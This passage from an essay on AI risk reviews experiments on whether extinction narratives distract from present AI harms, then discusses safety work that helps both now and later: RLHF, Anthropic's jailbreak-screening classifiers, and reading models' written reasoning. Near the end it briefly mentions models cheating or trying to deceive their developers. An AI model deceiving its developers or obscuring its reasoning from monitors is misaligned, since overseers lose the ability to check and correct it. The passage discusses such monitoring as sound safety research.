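Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

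One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

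Reading about existential risk changed the average ratings as follows:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark changes that could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjust for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three studies.

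If existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows should be negative. Only one figure is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study. It narrowly missed the significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.051, against 0.05), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. People in every group of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

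The paper's title overstates these results. Hoes and Gilardi describe them more fairly in the text, where they write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the participants were members of an online survey panel, not ministers or editors.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave part of the charge untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it happens in institutions, through funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. People can often worry about two things at once, but a committee that spent four of its ten yearly AI hearings on superintelligence would have only six for other AI issues.

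Talk of extinction may also attract less public attention than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns based on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

Others deny that anyone has to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how the harms AI does now could make other catastrophes more likely or worse. For instance, false information could stop a government from responding properly to a pandemic. Someone who works on false information because of the harm it does today would then also reduce existential risk.

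This common ground is useful, but it does not remove every conflict. A funder with $1 million must still choose between an audit of a hiring program and a theory of machine goals, which have almost nothing in common.

### Work that is useful both now and later

Research that helps whenever AI arrives has a large advantage under the allocation rule. With the probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent used above, a method that removes one percentage point of risk only in the 30-year case has an expected benefit of 0.5 points. A method that removes 0.6 points in every case has an expected benefit of 0.6 points. Any harm the second method prevents before AGI arrives adds to its benefit.

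Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety technique in commercial use. People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the system for outputs that the second model rates highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They were interested more generally in how to give AI a goal that nobody can write down as a formula.

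In early 2022 OpenAI used the technique to train language models to follow instructions. Its human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, came out that November. The technique had gone from research paper to mass-market product in a little over five years, so a researcher who was 35 at the start was 40 at the end.

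The technique has probably prevented many harmful answers, but it also made language models much easier to sell, which attracted more money for building stronger ones. Some safety researchers therefore doubt that it was good overall. It is also doubtful whether the technique would work for superintelligence, because it relies on human judgement.

A more recent example is the use of separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen what users ask and what a chatbot answers. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That May, it began using such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 to block help with making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The figures are the company's own, but the research was applied to a product in public use within months.

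The classifiers protect people alive now, and protection against misuse will be even more necessary as models become more capable. The classifiers would do much less against a model that was itself trying to deceive its developers.

Reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer could help with that problem, because it can reveal cheating in today's models and could reveal more dangerous plans in later ones. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord considers readable reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. Ord also thinks that research which made AI more capable by making its reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. Developers would gain the extra capability immediately but lose a way to check later systems.
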